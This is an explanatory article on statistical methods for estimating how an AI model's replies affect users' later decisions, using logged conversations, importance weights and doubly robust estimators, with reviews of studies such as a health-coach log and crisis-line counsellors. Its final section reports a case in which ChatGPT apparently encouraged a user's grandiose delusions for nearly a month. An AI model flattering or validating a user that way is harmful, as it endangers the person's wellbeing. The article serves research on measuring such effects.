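To evaluate a policy that differs at every turn, one needs the probability of the whole conversation under each policy. That probability multiplies together the chance of every AI reply and the chance of every user message. The chances of the user messages are the same under both policies, given the history, so they cancel:

W = [π(a₁ | h₁) ÷ π₀(a₁ | h₁)] × [π(a₂ | h₂) ÷ π₀(a₂ | h₂)] × … × [π(a_T | h_T) ÷ π₀(a_T | h_T)]

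A great advantage of this method is that it doesn't require a model of the user, since real users wrote the messages in the log. The trouble is that it multiplies the weights from every turn. Suppose the squared weight averages 1.5 at each turn, whatever came before. This is a moderate change of policy, slightly smaller than always agreeing in the running example. The average squared weight over 20 turns is then 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

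| Turns at which the policies differ | What 10,000 conversations are worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 6,700 |
| 5 | about 1,300 |
| 10 | about 170 |
| 20 | about 3 |

If π differs from the logging policy π₀ only at turn nine, the ratio at every other turn equals 1, so estimating the effect of that turn requires only one weight. The estimate includes the reply's effect through the user's response, because the users in the log read the reply and reacted to it. However, it applies only when π₀ writes the rest of the conversation. To estimate the effect of the same reply when another policy writes the later turns, the researcher must also multiply by the weight for each of those turns.

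Large products can make an estimate wrong without making it look unstable. If the logarithms of the 20-turn weights follow a bell curve, the median conversation has a weight of about 0.02, and only one in thirteen has a weight above 1. A modest sample may contain none of the rare conversations with enormous weights, in which case the estimate of how many users act will be too low.

Evidence from multi-step tasks suggests that the problem is at least this bad in practice. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied language models that shop on a website, do household chores in a text game, carry out simulated science experiments and look up answers to questions. They used logs from one model to rank several versions of another, and ran those versions to find their real scores. Most versions differed only in how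 often a random action replaced the model's own. The importance weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, even though the researchers supplied the logging model's real token probabilities.

The rankings from plain importance sampling had an average correlation of −0.61 with the true ones, so they tended to be backwards. Dividing by the sum of the weights raised the correlation to 0.48. Liu and colleagues discount even that improvement, because a single logged run carried almost all the weight and some of the apparent agreement came from numbers so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Each correlation was computed from only five or ten policies, so the exact values mean little. The range of the weights is more informative, and the tasks did not even involve human users.

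### Why replies have to be grouped

Changing only one turn does not solve the variance problem if the weight is computed from the exact text of the reply. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) points out that the weight for a long text is therefore also a long product, with severe variance. Suppose two models are so similar that the squared weight of each token averages 1.02. Over a reply of 200 tokens, the average squared weight becomes 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52, so 10,000 reweighted conversations give an estimate about as precise as 190 unweighted ones would. With 20 such replies, the average squared weight is about 2.5 × 10³⁴.

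People who train language models often face this difficulty, because they reuse text from an older copy of the model and correct for the difference with importance weights. One common shortcut gives each token its own ratio and ignores the tokens before it. Another takes the geometric mean of the ratios, so a 200-token reply that is 52 times as likely under the new model gets a weight of 1.02 instead of 52. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that both are biased as importance weights.

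In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching over several turns, with an importance weight for each token. Around steps 250 to 300, the share of valid searches and the success rate fell sharply, and the updates became extremely large. Just before this, the weights had become highly variable on tokens that only affect formatting. Poor estimates of which actions were worthwhile also contributed to the failure.

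Using one weight per turn, calculated as a geometric mean, shrank the updates by several orders of magnitude and prevented the explosion, but performance still dropped sharply at times. Training became stable only after Li and colleagues also scaled down updates in which many tokens had extreme weights. These results apply only partly to evaluation. Errors build up in training because a bad update changes the model that writes the next batch of text, whereas an evaluator calculates an estimate once. The geometric mean is also a poor choice for evaluation because it removes the full correction that an evaluator needs.

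The better option is to give up on exact wording and sort replies into types, such as agreeing and questioning. The weight for a type k is

w = π(k | h) ÷ π₀(k | h), where π₀(k | h) = Σ π₀(a | h) over all replies a of type k

The 0.9 probability of agreeing with a committed user is the sum of the minuscule probabilities of thousands of differently worded replies. There are too many to add up one by one, but anyone with the logging model can estimate the total by giving it the same history again, generating 100 replies and counting how many are of each type. This also works for models that write out hidden reasoning before they reply, where the probability of a reply is not simply the product of its tokens' probabilities. Rare types need more samples. If a type's true probability is 0.10, an estimate from 100 replies will often fall between 0.07 and 0.13, which puts the weight between 14 and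 8.

Grouping adds no bias when the differences it ignores have no effect on the outcome. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a model shows a person a ranked list of replies, and the person reorders it by preference. The paper assumes that the person's preferences depend on which replies are in the list, not on the order in which the model put them. The weights can therefore use the probability of the set of replies instead of the probability of the exact list. The set's probability is larger because it adds up all the orderings. If there are only seven candidate replies and the list contains all of them, the model can order them in 5,040 ways, but every policy produces the same set, so every weight is exactly 1.

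Replies of the same type are never fully interchangeable. A type-level weight assumes that the choice to agree or question follows π, while the wording still comes from the old model, π₀. The estimate therefore describes the effect of agreement as the old model expresses it. Narrower types capture more of the wording, but each has a lower probability and therefore larger weights. Mistakes in sorting the replies usually make the two types look more alike than they are. The difference between agreeing and questioning also includes the effects of other features that tend to accompany each, which is the feature bundling that Fresh and Shin describe.

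### Taming large weights

Even with sensible types, some weights will be large. One remedy is self-normalisation, which divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of conversations. Suppose the assistant had by chance questioned 40 committed users instead of 50, and 16 of them had acted. The ordinary estimate for always questioning would be 21 per cent. The weights would sum to 900, so the self-normalised estimate would be 23.3 per cent, closer to the true 25. Self-normalised estimates have a small bias that fades as the log grows, but they always stay within the range of the observed outcomes.

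Clipping is a cruder method that sets a ceiling on the weights. This reduces the variance but, as *Stable Asynchrony* notes, introduces bias. With a ceiling of 5 in the original example, the 50 questioned committed users get half the weight they should. The estimate for always questioning drops from 25 to 15 per cent, or to 20 per cent with self-normalisation. Agreement then appears to raise the share of users who act by 15 or 20 points, when the true effect is 10. The bias comes from users who rarely received the reply in question, and safety researchers often care about these users most. A study that clips should therefore report how the answer changes with the ceiling.

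The average weight is a useful check because it should be close to 1. *Advantage Matching* (2026) reports averages that drifted from 1 in a training run, and attributes the drift to a mismatch between the model and the serving software that generated the text. An average below 1 can also mean that the sample is missing the rare large weights.

Real weights can also be more extreme than a bell curve implies. In a small model studied in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effective sample size fell below half the batch size when the log-probabilities differed by an average of 0.15 per token. The bell-curve formula gives a threshold of 0.35.

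### Can a log rule out hidden traits?

Unlike a human counsellor, a language model has nothing to go on but its history. The software computes a probability for each possible token from that history and then picks one with a random number. For any hidden trait U, such as how determined the user really is, it follows that

P(A = a | H = h, U = u) = P(A = a | H = h)

If this assumption holds, an AI log is a kind of unplanned randomised trial in which the probability of each reply depends on the conversation history. Fresh and Shin doubt that it holds. The appendix to their paper derives the bias in message effects by assuming that hidden traits remain linked to the next message even after the researcher holds the history fixed.

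This is plausible for a human conversation partner, but for a model it conflicts with Fresh and Shin's definition of a policy, in which the probabilities of the next message depend only on the history. In their causal diagram, the user's traits influence the user's messages, which are part of the history, and the history influences the reply. Fixing the complete history blocks that path. Their objection holds when the researcher fixes less than the model received, and they show separately that fixing only a summary of the history brings the bias back.

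Suppose that, in the running example, some of the 500 committed users have mentioned small children, and the assistant questions those users more often.

| Committed users | Acted after agreement | Acted after a question | Chance of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned children | 27 of 90 (30%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 1 in 4 |
| Did not | 198 of 360 (55%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 1 in 19 |
| All | 225 of 450 (50%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 1 in 10 |

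The bottom row is identical to the original example, but here the reply makes no difference to any committed user. A researcher who knows only that these users sound committed will give every questioned user a weight of 10 and find a 10-point effect. If the log also records the model's probability of giving each reply, based on everything it had read, the weights for questioned users become 4 and 19. The weighted number who act is then 9 × 4 + 11 × 19 = 245 of 500. The same calculation for agreement also gives 245, so the researcher correctly finds no effect, without needing to know that children were a factor.

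The argument for AI logs is sound, but it requires the complete input and the correct probabilities. Several common features of real products violate these requirements.

Two of these problems are unlogged memory and the routing of different kinds of users to different models. The company can fix both by logging the stored notes and which model answered.

Model updates change the probability of each reply. A conversation history that led the model to agree 90 per cent of the time in March might do so 60 per cent of the time in June. Recomputing the March probabilities with the June model therefore gives the wrong weights, and once the company has retired the March model, nobody can recompute them correctly. Fresh and Shin add that when a system learns from conversations or shares a store of retrieved material between users, one user's chat can alter another's, so there is no fixed policy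 to evaluate.

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so a given history leads to one reply with probability 1 and every other reply has probability 0. Overlap therefore fails completely. The log may still contain both agreement and questions, but only after different histories, so reweighting cannot recover how they would compare after the same history. Settings that discard unlikely tokens also reduce the probability of rare replies to 0.

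The model's first reply is sampled at random, but a user who keeps regenerating it until the assistant agrees has chosen the reply that stays in the conversation. Analysts should use the first reply, regardless of what the user did next.

The real log used in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) was far from ideal. Seven students used a health coach that could search the web, run code on their fitness data and send emails, and they rated 280 of its replies. Ozolcer and Bae sorted the replies into eight types, according to which tool the coach used, if any, and whether the answer was concise or detailed. The probabilities of these types were not available, so Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to estimate them from features of the turn and the user. The estimates for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average.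 An error of that size can turn a true probability of 0.10 into an estimate of 0.26, which reduces the weight from 10 to less than 4. The classifiers also worked from a summary of the history, so Fresh and Shin's objection applies.

In Ozolcer and Bae's study, the ranking of policies depended on the score used. On a score for tool success and engagement, self-normalised importance sampling rated a policy of never using tools above one of always using them, by 0.328 to 0.229. The order reversed on a combined score that also included users' ratings and varied the importance of each part with the user's health literacy. Ozolcer and Bae capped the importance weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29 per cent of them, so extreme weights don't explain the reversal. They also treat each turn separately and make no claim about long-term value.

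No published study appears to combine recorded reply probabilities, human users and an outcome measured well after the conversation. A company could make such a study possible by storing every reply with its full input, the model version, the sampling settings and the probabilities at the time. Outside researchers rarely have more than part of the input.

### Learning the weights instead

If the reply probabilities are unavailable, one can try to learn the weights from the logged conversations. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, did this for the chatbots of the time with ENIGMA, a method that estimates how much more often each logged history and reply would occur together under the new system than in the log.

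Jiang and colleagues join the end of each conversation to the start of another, so that a system running indefinitely would reach each combination of history and reply with a fixed frequency. Because the frequencies are fixed, the right weights give any function of the history and reply the same average at one step as at the next, provided that the new system chooses the next reply. A network built on RoBERTa, an older language model, adjusts the weights until training finds no function whose two averages differ. The estimate is then the weighted average of the scores that people gave to the logged conversations. They found that the method failed to recover the true scores without self-normalisation.

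For the first test, 20 people each held five conversations with each of 24 flight-booking agents and scored them. Jiang and colleagues predicted each agent's score from the other 23 agents' conversations. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.96 with the real scores, compared with 0.73 for a method that has the agent talk to a simulated customer. Some agents were so bad that they would have been easy to identify with any method, but among the reasonably good ones the correlations were 0.89 and 0.37. The second test used 3,316 conversations with 29 agents made for small talk, and the correlation was 0.97. It fell to 0.65 when the researchers removed conversations with agents similar to the one they were evaluating.

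That drop matters more than the high figures, because a new model often differs from everything in the log. Jiang and colleagues say that no method of this kind works when the weights have to be very large. Their method also scores whole systems, so a correlation across 29 chatbots is no evidence that the weights could isolate the effect of one reply.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) starts with human-scored replies from an old model and unscored replies from a new one. It converts each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then weights the old replies so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones, using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one pile of material into the shape of another with the least effort. Small judge models score the new replies, and the method uses the weighted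 old replies to correct the judges' errors.

Xiang and colleagues used the method to estimate how often people would prefer a model's reply to a competitor's. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when they used a weighted combination of small judges.

| Model to be scored | Importance sampling | Doubly robust (weights plus judges) | OTROPE | One large judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
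| GPT-4 | 41.4 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.2 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 22.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 15.9 |

OTROPE's advantage is less clear than it appears in the table. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its error varied by 7.7 points between repetitions, far more than its lead over the doubly robust estimate. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, with only 800 scored replies and the judges deciding by majority vote, its error was 8.3 points, compared with 9.1 for the doubly robust estimate. Token probabilities were unavailable for these models, so both rival methods used weights estimated by a classifier. Their large errors are a reason to be wary of estimated weights, but they don't show how well the methods would perform with known probabilities for a few types of reply.

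OTROPE assumes that judges make similar errors on replies with similar embeddings. Liu and colleagues' work on agents gives a reason to doubt this, because two texts that differ only in a negation can have similar embeddings but entirely different consequences. For a user deciding whether to quit a job, the difference between "you should resign" and "you should not resign" is the treatment whose effect we want to estimate. Xiang and colleagues tested single prompts with single replies and leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

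## Doubly robust estimates from logged conversations

Importance sampling uses only the outcomes of users who happened to get the reply in question, so its estimates are noisy when that reply is rare. An alternative is to fit an outcome model, a prediction of the later outcome from the history and the reply, and average its predictions over all users. This is more stable, but a bad model gives a bad answer however large the log is. A doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses the importance weights to correct them:

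DR(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [m(hᵢ, π) + wᵢ × (Yᵢ − m(hᵢ, aᵢ))]

Here m(hᵢ, aᵢ) is the predicted outcome for user i after the reply they got, and m(hᵢ, π) is the average prediction over the replies that π might have sent them. The second term is the weighted average of the model's errors. Statisticians have used such estimators for incomplete data since the 1970s. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) adapted them to logged decisions, such as a website's choice of which advertisement to show.

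### The running example, three times

In this example, the outcome model ignores the history, but the reply probabilities are correct. The model predicts that 39.3 per cent of users act after agreement and 15 per cent after a question, which are the raw shares in the log.

For a policy that always questions, the starting point is 15 per cent. The model expects 7.5 of the 50 questioned committed users to act, but 20 did. It expects 37.5 of the 250 questioned undecided users to act, but 25 did. The weights are 10 and 2, so the correction is

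(12.5 × 10 − 12.5 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 0.10

and the estimate becomes 25 per cent. The same steps lower the figure for always agreeing from 39.3 to 35 per cent.

If the outcome model is right about both kinds of user but the researcher assumes that the assistant agrees with everyone with probability 0.7, the weights are wrong. They don't bias the estimate, because they multiply errors that average zero among both committed and undecided users. If the outcome model and the weights are both wrong, the surplus of 12.5 and the shortfall of 12.5 get equal weight and cancel, so the raw shares stay uncorrected.

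| Outcome model | Assumed probability of agreeing | Always agree | Always question | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores history | Correct (0.9 or 0.5) | 39.3 − 4.3 = 35% | 15 + 10 = 25% | 10 points |
| Correct | 0.7 for everyone | 35 + 0 = 35% | 25 + 0 = 25% | 10 points |
| Ignores history | 0.7 for everyone | 39.3 + 0 = 39.3% | 15 + 0 = 15% | 24.3 points |

Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is a product of the two errors:

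bias = average of (1 − p ÷ p̂) × (m − true expected outcome)

where p is the true probability of the reply and p̂ the assumed one. If the prediction is 10 points off and the probability ratio is off by a tenth, the bias is only 1 point. But the first factor can also be large. Someone who assumes a probability of 0.02 when the truth is 0.10 multiplies the model's errors by −4, and would have done better to use the outcome model alone.

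If a company has recorded the right probabilities, its estimate is unbiased even if the outcome model is wrong, provided the model was fitted on other conversations. A good outcome model still makes the estimate more precise. In the running example, a correct model reduces the standard error for always questioning from 4.5 points to 3.6, about the same as having 55 per cent more users. Some noise remains because even a perfect model can't predict which individuals will act.

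Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine public classification datasets. They hid the result of every choice except one picked at random, then checked each estimate against the hidden results. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator was more accurate. The outcome model alone had a much larger bias because it was too simple for the data.

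### When the replies are whole texts

The running example has only two types of reply, so averaging the predictions is easy. When replies are full texts, the researcher can sample new replies from π for the logged histories and average the predictions for those. A judge model (a language model that scores replies) can serve as the outcome model.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) uses this formula to train language models on readers' reactions. It uses datasets in which texts were randomly assigned to readers, so the probability of each text is known. The outcome model can therefore learn from confounded data, such as upvotes from people who chose what to read, without biasing the result. The outcome model reduces the variance if it predicts better than a constant and the researcher generates far more new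 texts than there are recorded reactions.

However, weights for exact wording can make the correction almost disappear. Xiang and colleagues simulated 1,000 scored replies from an old model and 2,000 unscored ones from a new model. When the two models differed enough, nearly all the weights were close to zero, which left the estimate as little more than the judge's own scores. Dropping the weights and subtracting the judge's average error on the old replies works only if the judge makes the same errors on the new ones. Weights for broad types of reply are safer here too.

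### Many changed turns

For a policy that differs at every turn, Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, apply the one-turn formula repeatedly, starting from the end of the conversation. If the only outcome comes after the last turn, T, then

D_t = V̂(h_t) + w_t × [D_{t+1} − Q̂(h_t, a_t)], with D_{T+1} = Y

Q̂ is the predicted outcome if the assistant sends reply a_t and π writes the rest. V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the replies that π might send. The estimate is the average of D₁ over all conversations.

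Suppose that π always asks questions, and that the last two turns of a conversation are both questions, with weights of 10 and 2. The model gives the user a 40 per cent chance of acting at turn nine and, after the user's next message, a 30 per cent chance at turn ten. If the user goes ahead, then

D₁₀ = 0.3 + 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.7

D₉ = 0.4 + 10 × (1.7 − 0.4) = 13.4

If the user doesn't go ahead, D₉ is −6.6. Plain importance sampling would give 20 if the user goes ahead and 0 if not. None of these numbers can be read as one person's chance of acting, and only their average over many conversations is meaningful. The two results differ by 20 with either method, because the outcome model shifts both by the same amount.

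Jiang and Li prove that this limit is unavoidable when the situation can be described only by the whole history, as in a conversation. Without further assumptions, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect outcome model, and that variance still contains the squared product of the weights. If the squared weight averages 1.5 at each turn, as in the earlier example, and a variance of 0.2 remains in a yes-or-no outcome after 20 turns, the standard error from 10,000 conversations is at least 26 percentage points. If the policies differ at only one turn, the same remaining variance contributes about half a percentage point, because the weights at the other turns are all 1. The one-turn formula is then enough.

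Researchers can get more accurate estimates by assuming more about how people respond. Jiang and Li tried this with 22-step records of a charity's emails to potential donors. They used a variant of their estimator that also uses a model of how a donor's situation changes, and it was the most accurate method in every comparison. But the true answers came from a simulator fitted to the records, and they fitted the variant's model of donors in the same way, so that model was almost perfect. Researchers have no comparably good model of what a chatbot user will write next.

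Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, accept a little bias in return for much less variance. Their weighted doubly robust estimator does this by self-normalising the weights at each step. On small simulated problems, it was always more accurate than the other methods that weight every step, often by a factor of more than ten. It also beat the outcome model alone when that model was wrong, because more data did not correct the model's error. The model alone did better when it was right, because the weights only amplified random variation.

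Their other estimator, MAGIC, uses weights up to some step and the outcome model after that. It combines the estimates from several such cut-off points to minimise the estimated error. It did best on a problem where important facts are hidden at first, as when a tutoring program starts without information about what a student understands. Conversations in which users gradually explain their situation are somewhat similar, but nobody appears to have tested MAGIC on them.

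### Errors that neither part can correct

The double protection covers a mistake in either the reply probabilities or the outcome model, but unrecorded causes can make both wrong at once. In the earlier variation where some committed users had mentioned small children, the reply had no effect on any committed user, yet their totals in the log were the same as in the original example. A researcher who doesn't know about the children will fit an outcome model that predicts 50 and 40 per cent, and a reply probability of 0.9. Both match the data exactly, so the doubly robust estimate for these users is a 10-point effect, although the true effect is zero.

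*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies logs in which users choose their own model, so people who like brief answers may pick a terse model and also rate it highly. Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with a small trial that assigns models at random and a replay in which each model answers the stored prompts. The trial provides an unbiased way to score the replayed answers. Together, the trial and replay are enough to identify each model's value, and the log only makes the estimate more precise. Of the six ways of using the log that they compared, none was always best.

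Their proof requires that a user's hidden traits do not affect the answer once the prompt and the model are fixed. They say this generally fails over several rounds, because the user's traits shape what the model sees next. It could still hold for one changed reply if the stored prompt includes the full history and the same policy writes every later reply. But their tests used summarising and coding tasks, not conversations.

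The log may also lack overlap, meaning that the assistant never sent a particular reply to some kind of user. The estimate of that reply's effect for those users then rests entirely on the outcome model, and researchers can't use the log to confirm that model's predictions. The formula still produces a number, so a researcher has to check separately how often each kind of user received each reply.

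Badly measured outcomes can also bias the estimates. Suppose one in five of the users who went ahead after being questioned deny it out of embarrassment. The estimate for always questioning drops from 25 to 20 per cent, and the effect of agreement rises from 10 points to 15. The outcome model learns from the same false answers, so it can't reveal the problem.

Users who drop out can reverse the direction of the result. If half of those who acted after agreement ignore the follow-up survey and everybody else answers it, the estimate for always agreeing falls to 22 per cent, and agreement seems to make people less likely to act. Researchers can give more weight to respondents who resemble the missing users, but that fails here because whether users respond depends on the outcome itself. A user who closes the app straight after a blunt question also belongs in the analysis, because the departure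 may be part of the reply's effect.

### A health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae also used a doubly robust estimator in their health-coach study, one of the few applications to real conversations with a language model. They studied when the coach should use a tool and whether its answers should be concise or detailed. Seven students had 23 sessions with the coach and rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars.

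Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate the reply probabilities, so they multiplied a probability for the tool by one for the style. The average error was about 5 percentage points for style and 16 for tools. Ozolcer and Bae capped the resulting weights at 50.

They used self-normalised importance sampling for tool success and engagement, and the doubly robust formula for satisfaction. A fifth of the replies had no rating, so they also divided each correction by the estimated chance that the user would rate that reply. Whether a reply got a rating was partly predictable. Given one rated and one unrated reply, their model identified the rated one 71 per cent of the time.

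Replies that used a tool averaged 4.02 stars, compared with 4.38 for the others, a gap of 0.4 standard deviations. The doubly robust estimates for always and never using tools were only 0.03 standard deviations apart. The smaller gap would make sense if users tended to need tools for harder requests, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Always using tools scored 0.304 (interval 0.001 to 0.524) on the combined measure of satisfaction, tool success and engagement, compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using them. The intervals overlap, and they are probably too narrow because they come from resampling sessions as if sessions with the same student were independent.

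Ozolcer and Bae put more emphasis on differences between users. They grouped the students by health literacy and by self-efficacy, meaning confidence in their ability to cope. Always using tools seemed to raise satisfaction by 0.53 standard deviations among students with high literacy and low self-efficacy, and to lower it by 1.44 among those with low literacy and high self-efficacy.

With seven students in four groups, at least one group had a single member. Over all users, always using tools lowered the score for tool success and engagement by 0.10 and satisfaction by 0.03, but no single set of group sizes produces both figures from the differences within the four groups. Self-normalisation may explain part of this mismatch, because it can give a group more weight under one policy than under another.

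The double protection was weak in this study because the reply probabilities and the satisfaction predictions depended on the same summary of each conversation and user. Anything missing from that summary could bias both. Ozolcer and Bae write that they "do not claim unbiased long-horizon policy value". The study shows that a small team can run the calculation on a real log, but it provides very little evidence about whether tools help people become healthier.

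### Guesses about replies that nobody sent

A log contains the outcome of only one reply to each conversation history. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose adding annotations, which are predictions of what would have happened after a different choice. An expert could read the 450 conversations in which the assistant agreed with a committed user and estimate how many of those users would have acted if the assistant had questioned them instead.

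The annotations may be wrong. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares using them in the outcome model of a doubly robust estimator, in its weighted correction, and in both.

Suppose the expert guesses 30 per cent when the true figure is 40. If we treat the guesses as real outcomes, we count 135 imagined users and 20 real ones who acted, or 31 per cent of the 500 committed users. The estimated effect of agreement over all users is then 14.5 points instead of 10.

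If the annotations only help to fit the outcome model, that model also predicts 31 per cent, but the correction still uses only real outcomes. Of the 50 committed users whom the assistant questioned, 20 acted, 4.5 more than predicted. With a weight of 10, this difference adds 9 percentage points and brings the estimate back to 40 per cent. Mandyam and colleagues prove that this approach is unbiased even when the annotations are biased, as long as the reply probabilities are known and each reply had a real chance of occurring. If the correction also uses annotations, any bias in them biases the estimate.

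They tested the methods in two medical simulators, one based on the HeartSteps trial. As they made the annotations more biased, the error of the version that used them only in the outcome model hardly changed, while the errors of the others grew.

They also used hospital records of patients who received potassium. The task was to predict how well the doses given to patients with kidney disease would work, using data from patients without it. OpenAI's o1 supplied the annotations by predicting what a patient's potassium level would have been after a different dose. With 100 annotations, error was lowest when they were used only in the outcome model, although that model was almost as accurate without any correction.

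Those tests involved a single decision followed by a blood test two hours later. Predicting whether a person will resign next month is much harder, and annotators may share the same mistaken beliefs about how people respond to advice. The method also still needs overlap. If the assistant had never questioned a committed user, there would be no real outcomes to correct the expert's 30 per cent estimate.

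### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

A company that has just changed its assistant may want to know how many users will quit within a year, without waiting a year to find out. It may have only a week of data since the change, but it also has older records that cover both the first week and the rest of the year. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) shows how to combine the two.

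Let s be everything recorded in the first week, and let f(s) be a prediction of the final outcome fitted to the old records. The doubly robust estimate is

average of f(s) among the new users + average of w(s) × [Y − f(s)] in the old records

where w(s) measures how much more common that kind of first week is with the new assistant. To estimate an effect, the company makes the same calculation for a comparison group and subtracts.

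Suppose that, in the old records, 60 per cent of users who had made a plan by the end of the first week later resigned, compared with 15 per cent of the others. If 40 per cent of the new users have made a plan, the prediction is

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 15% = 33%

This is valid only if users whose first weeks look the same go on to have the same average outcome with either assistant:

E_π[Y | s] = E_π₀[Y | s]

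Nam and colleagues call this condition soft surrogacy. It is weaker than the usual requirement for early stand-ins, which must hold under any later policy, but it can still fail easily. If the new assistant keeps questioning people after they have made a plan, perhaps only 45 per cent of them will resign, and the true figure will be 27 per cent rather than 33. In the extreme case that Nam and colleagues describe, two policies act identically until the last step, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them.

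The old records must also include users whose first weeks resemble those of the new users. They don't have to include the new assistant's replies, so the method can evaluate replies that the old assistant never sent. However, real users have to receive those replies for a week.

Nam and colleagues tested the method in simulators of HIV and sepsis treatment, where they thought the condition probably did not hold exactly. In the sepsis simulator, after 2 of 20 steps, their estimates had errors of 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.07 for extrapolating from early rewards and 0.02 for following 500 patients to the end. In the HIV simulator, their methods were far more accurate than extrapolation after 20 of 200 steps. After 50 steps, extending the latest reward was more accurate because most patients had stabilised. The doubly robust versions were not consistently better than the plain predictions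 in either simulator.

The condition is easier to meet for a single changed reply, because the same policy writes the later turns on both branches. But the first week's record must still capture everything about the user that the reply changed and that affects the outcome. An agreeing reply might settle someone's mind without changing anything they type that week, and the prediction would then miss part of the reply's effect.

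## Observational studies and single transcripts

Importance weights and doubly robust estimates are most trustworthy when a company has recorded how likely each reply was, but these probabilities are usually unavailable. Public chat logs and the transcripts that users give to journalists don't include them, and a human counsellor has none to record. Without them, researchers need some other reason to believe that the people who received one reply were like the people who received another.

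### Volunteers on a crisis line

Crisis Text Line connects people in distress with trained volunteer counsellors by text message. In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) asked which habits make a counsellor more effective. They studied the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors. One outcome was whether the person seeking help rated the conversation as helpful. Only 29 per cent of conversations were rated, and 87 per cent of those were rated helpful. The other outcome was whether the conversation came to a proper close, as 72 per cent did, or the person stopped replying.

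Comparing good conversations with bad ones is misleading, partly because counsellors who work at different times meet different people. Suicidal thoughts come up in 28 per cent of conversations in the morning and 22 per cent in the afternoon. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 75 per cent of conversations close properly, compared with 68 per cent between noon and 6 p.m. A counsellor who works nights could therefore look better than an equally skilled one who works afternoons. But the service assigns people to the counsellors on a shift more or less at random, so Zhang and colleagues compared only counsellors who had worked the same six-hour period on the same weekday in the same three months.

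Random assignment doesn't solve the other problem, which is that a counsellor's messages depend on the person being helped. Counsellors write "you're welcome" after someone thanks them. The phrase will turn up in conversations that went well, but telling counsellors to use it more often would achieve nothing. The researchers therefore measured each counsellor's habits in the even-numbered conversations and the outcomes in the odd-numbered ones. One person's gratitude can't affect how the counsellor wrote to somebody else. The quantity they estimated was

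E[Y | T = τ_J] − E[Y | T = τ_K]

where T is a conversational tendency, and τ_J and τ_K are the tendencies of counsellors J and K. It is the expected difference in outcome if J takes a conversation instead of K.

Several apparent effects shrank or vanished. Conversations that closed properly were longer, at 28.4 messages compared with 20.0, but abandoned conversations are bound to be short. After both corrections, counsellors who tended to have long conversations were not significantly better at closing them. Positive language was also associated with good ratings, largely because counsellors write more cheerful messages to people who are easier to help. Writing longer messages and echoing the other person's words still looked promising for ratings.

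Zhang and colleagues then used habits from each counsellor's first 40 conversations to predict which of two counsellors on a shift would get better ratings later. The predictions were right 56.6 per cent of the time. In a simulation that gave every conversation on a shift to the top-ranked quarter of counsellors, ratings improved in 74 per cent of shifts. This assumes the extra work would not make those counsellors worse. When the outcome was proper closure instead of ratings, the predictions were right only 50.8 per cent of the time, and the simulated reassignment brought no significant improvement.

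These are effects of getting one counsellor rather than another. Counsellors who write at length may also be more eloquent, and Zhang and colleagues warn that instructing everyone to write more might do nothing. The effect of a single message is even harder to estimate, because no one randomises what a counsellor writes at the ninth turn of a conversation. Even the assignment of counsellors is not fully random, since the service gives priority to clear cases of suicidal thinking.

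### A million words with one user

In May 2025, Allan Brooks came to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. ChatGPT had encouraged these beliefs for nearly a month. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler analysed more than a million words of transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Such flags measure the content of the messages, so they can't show how the messages affected Brooks.

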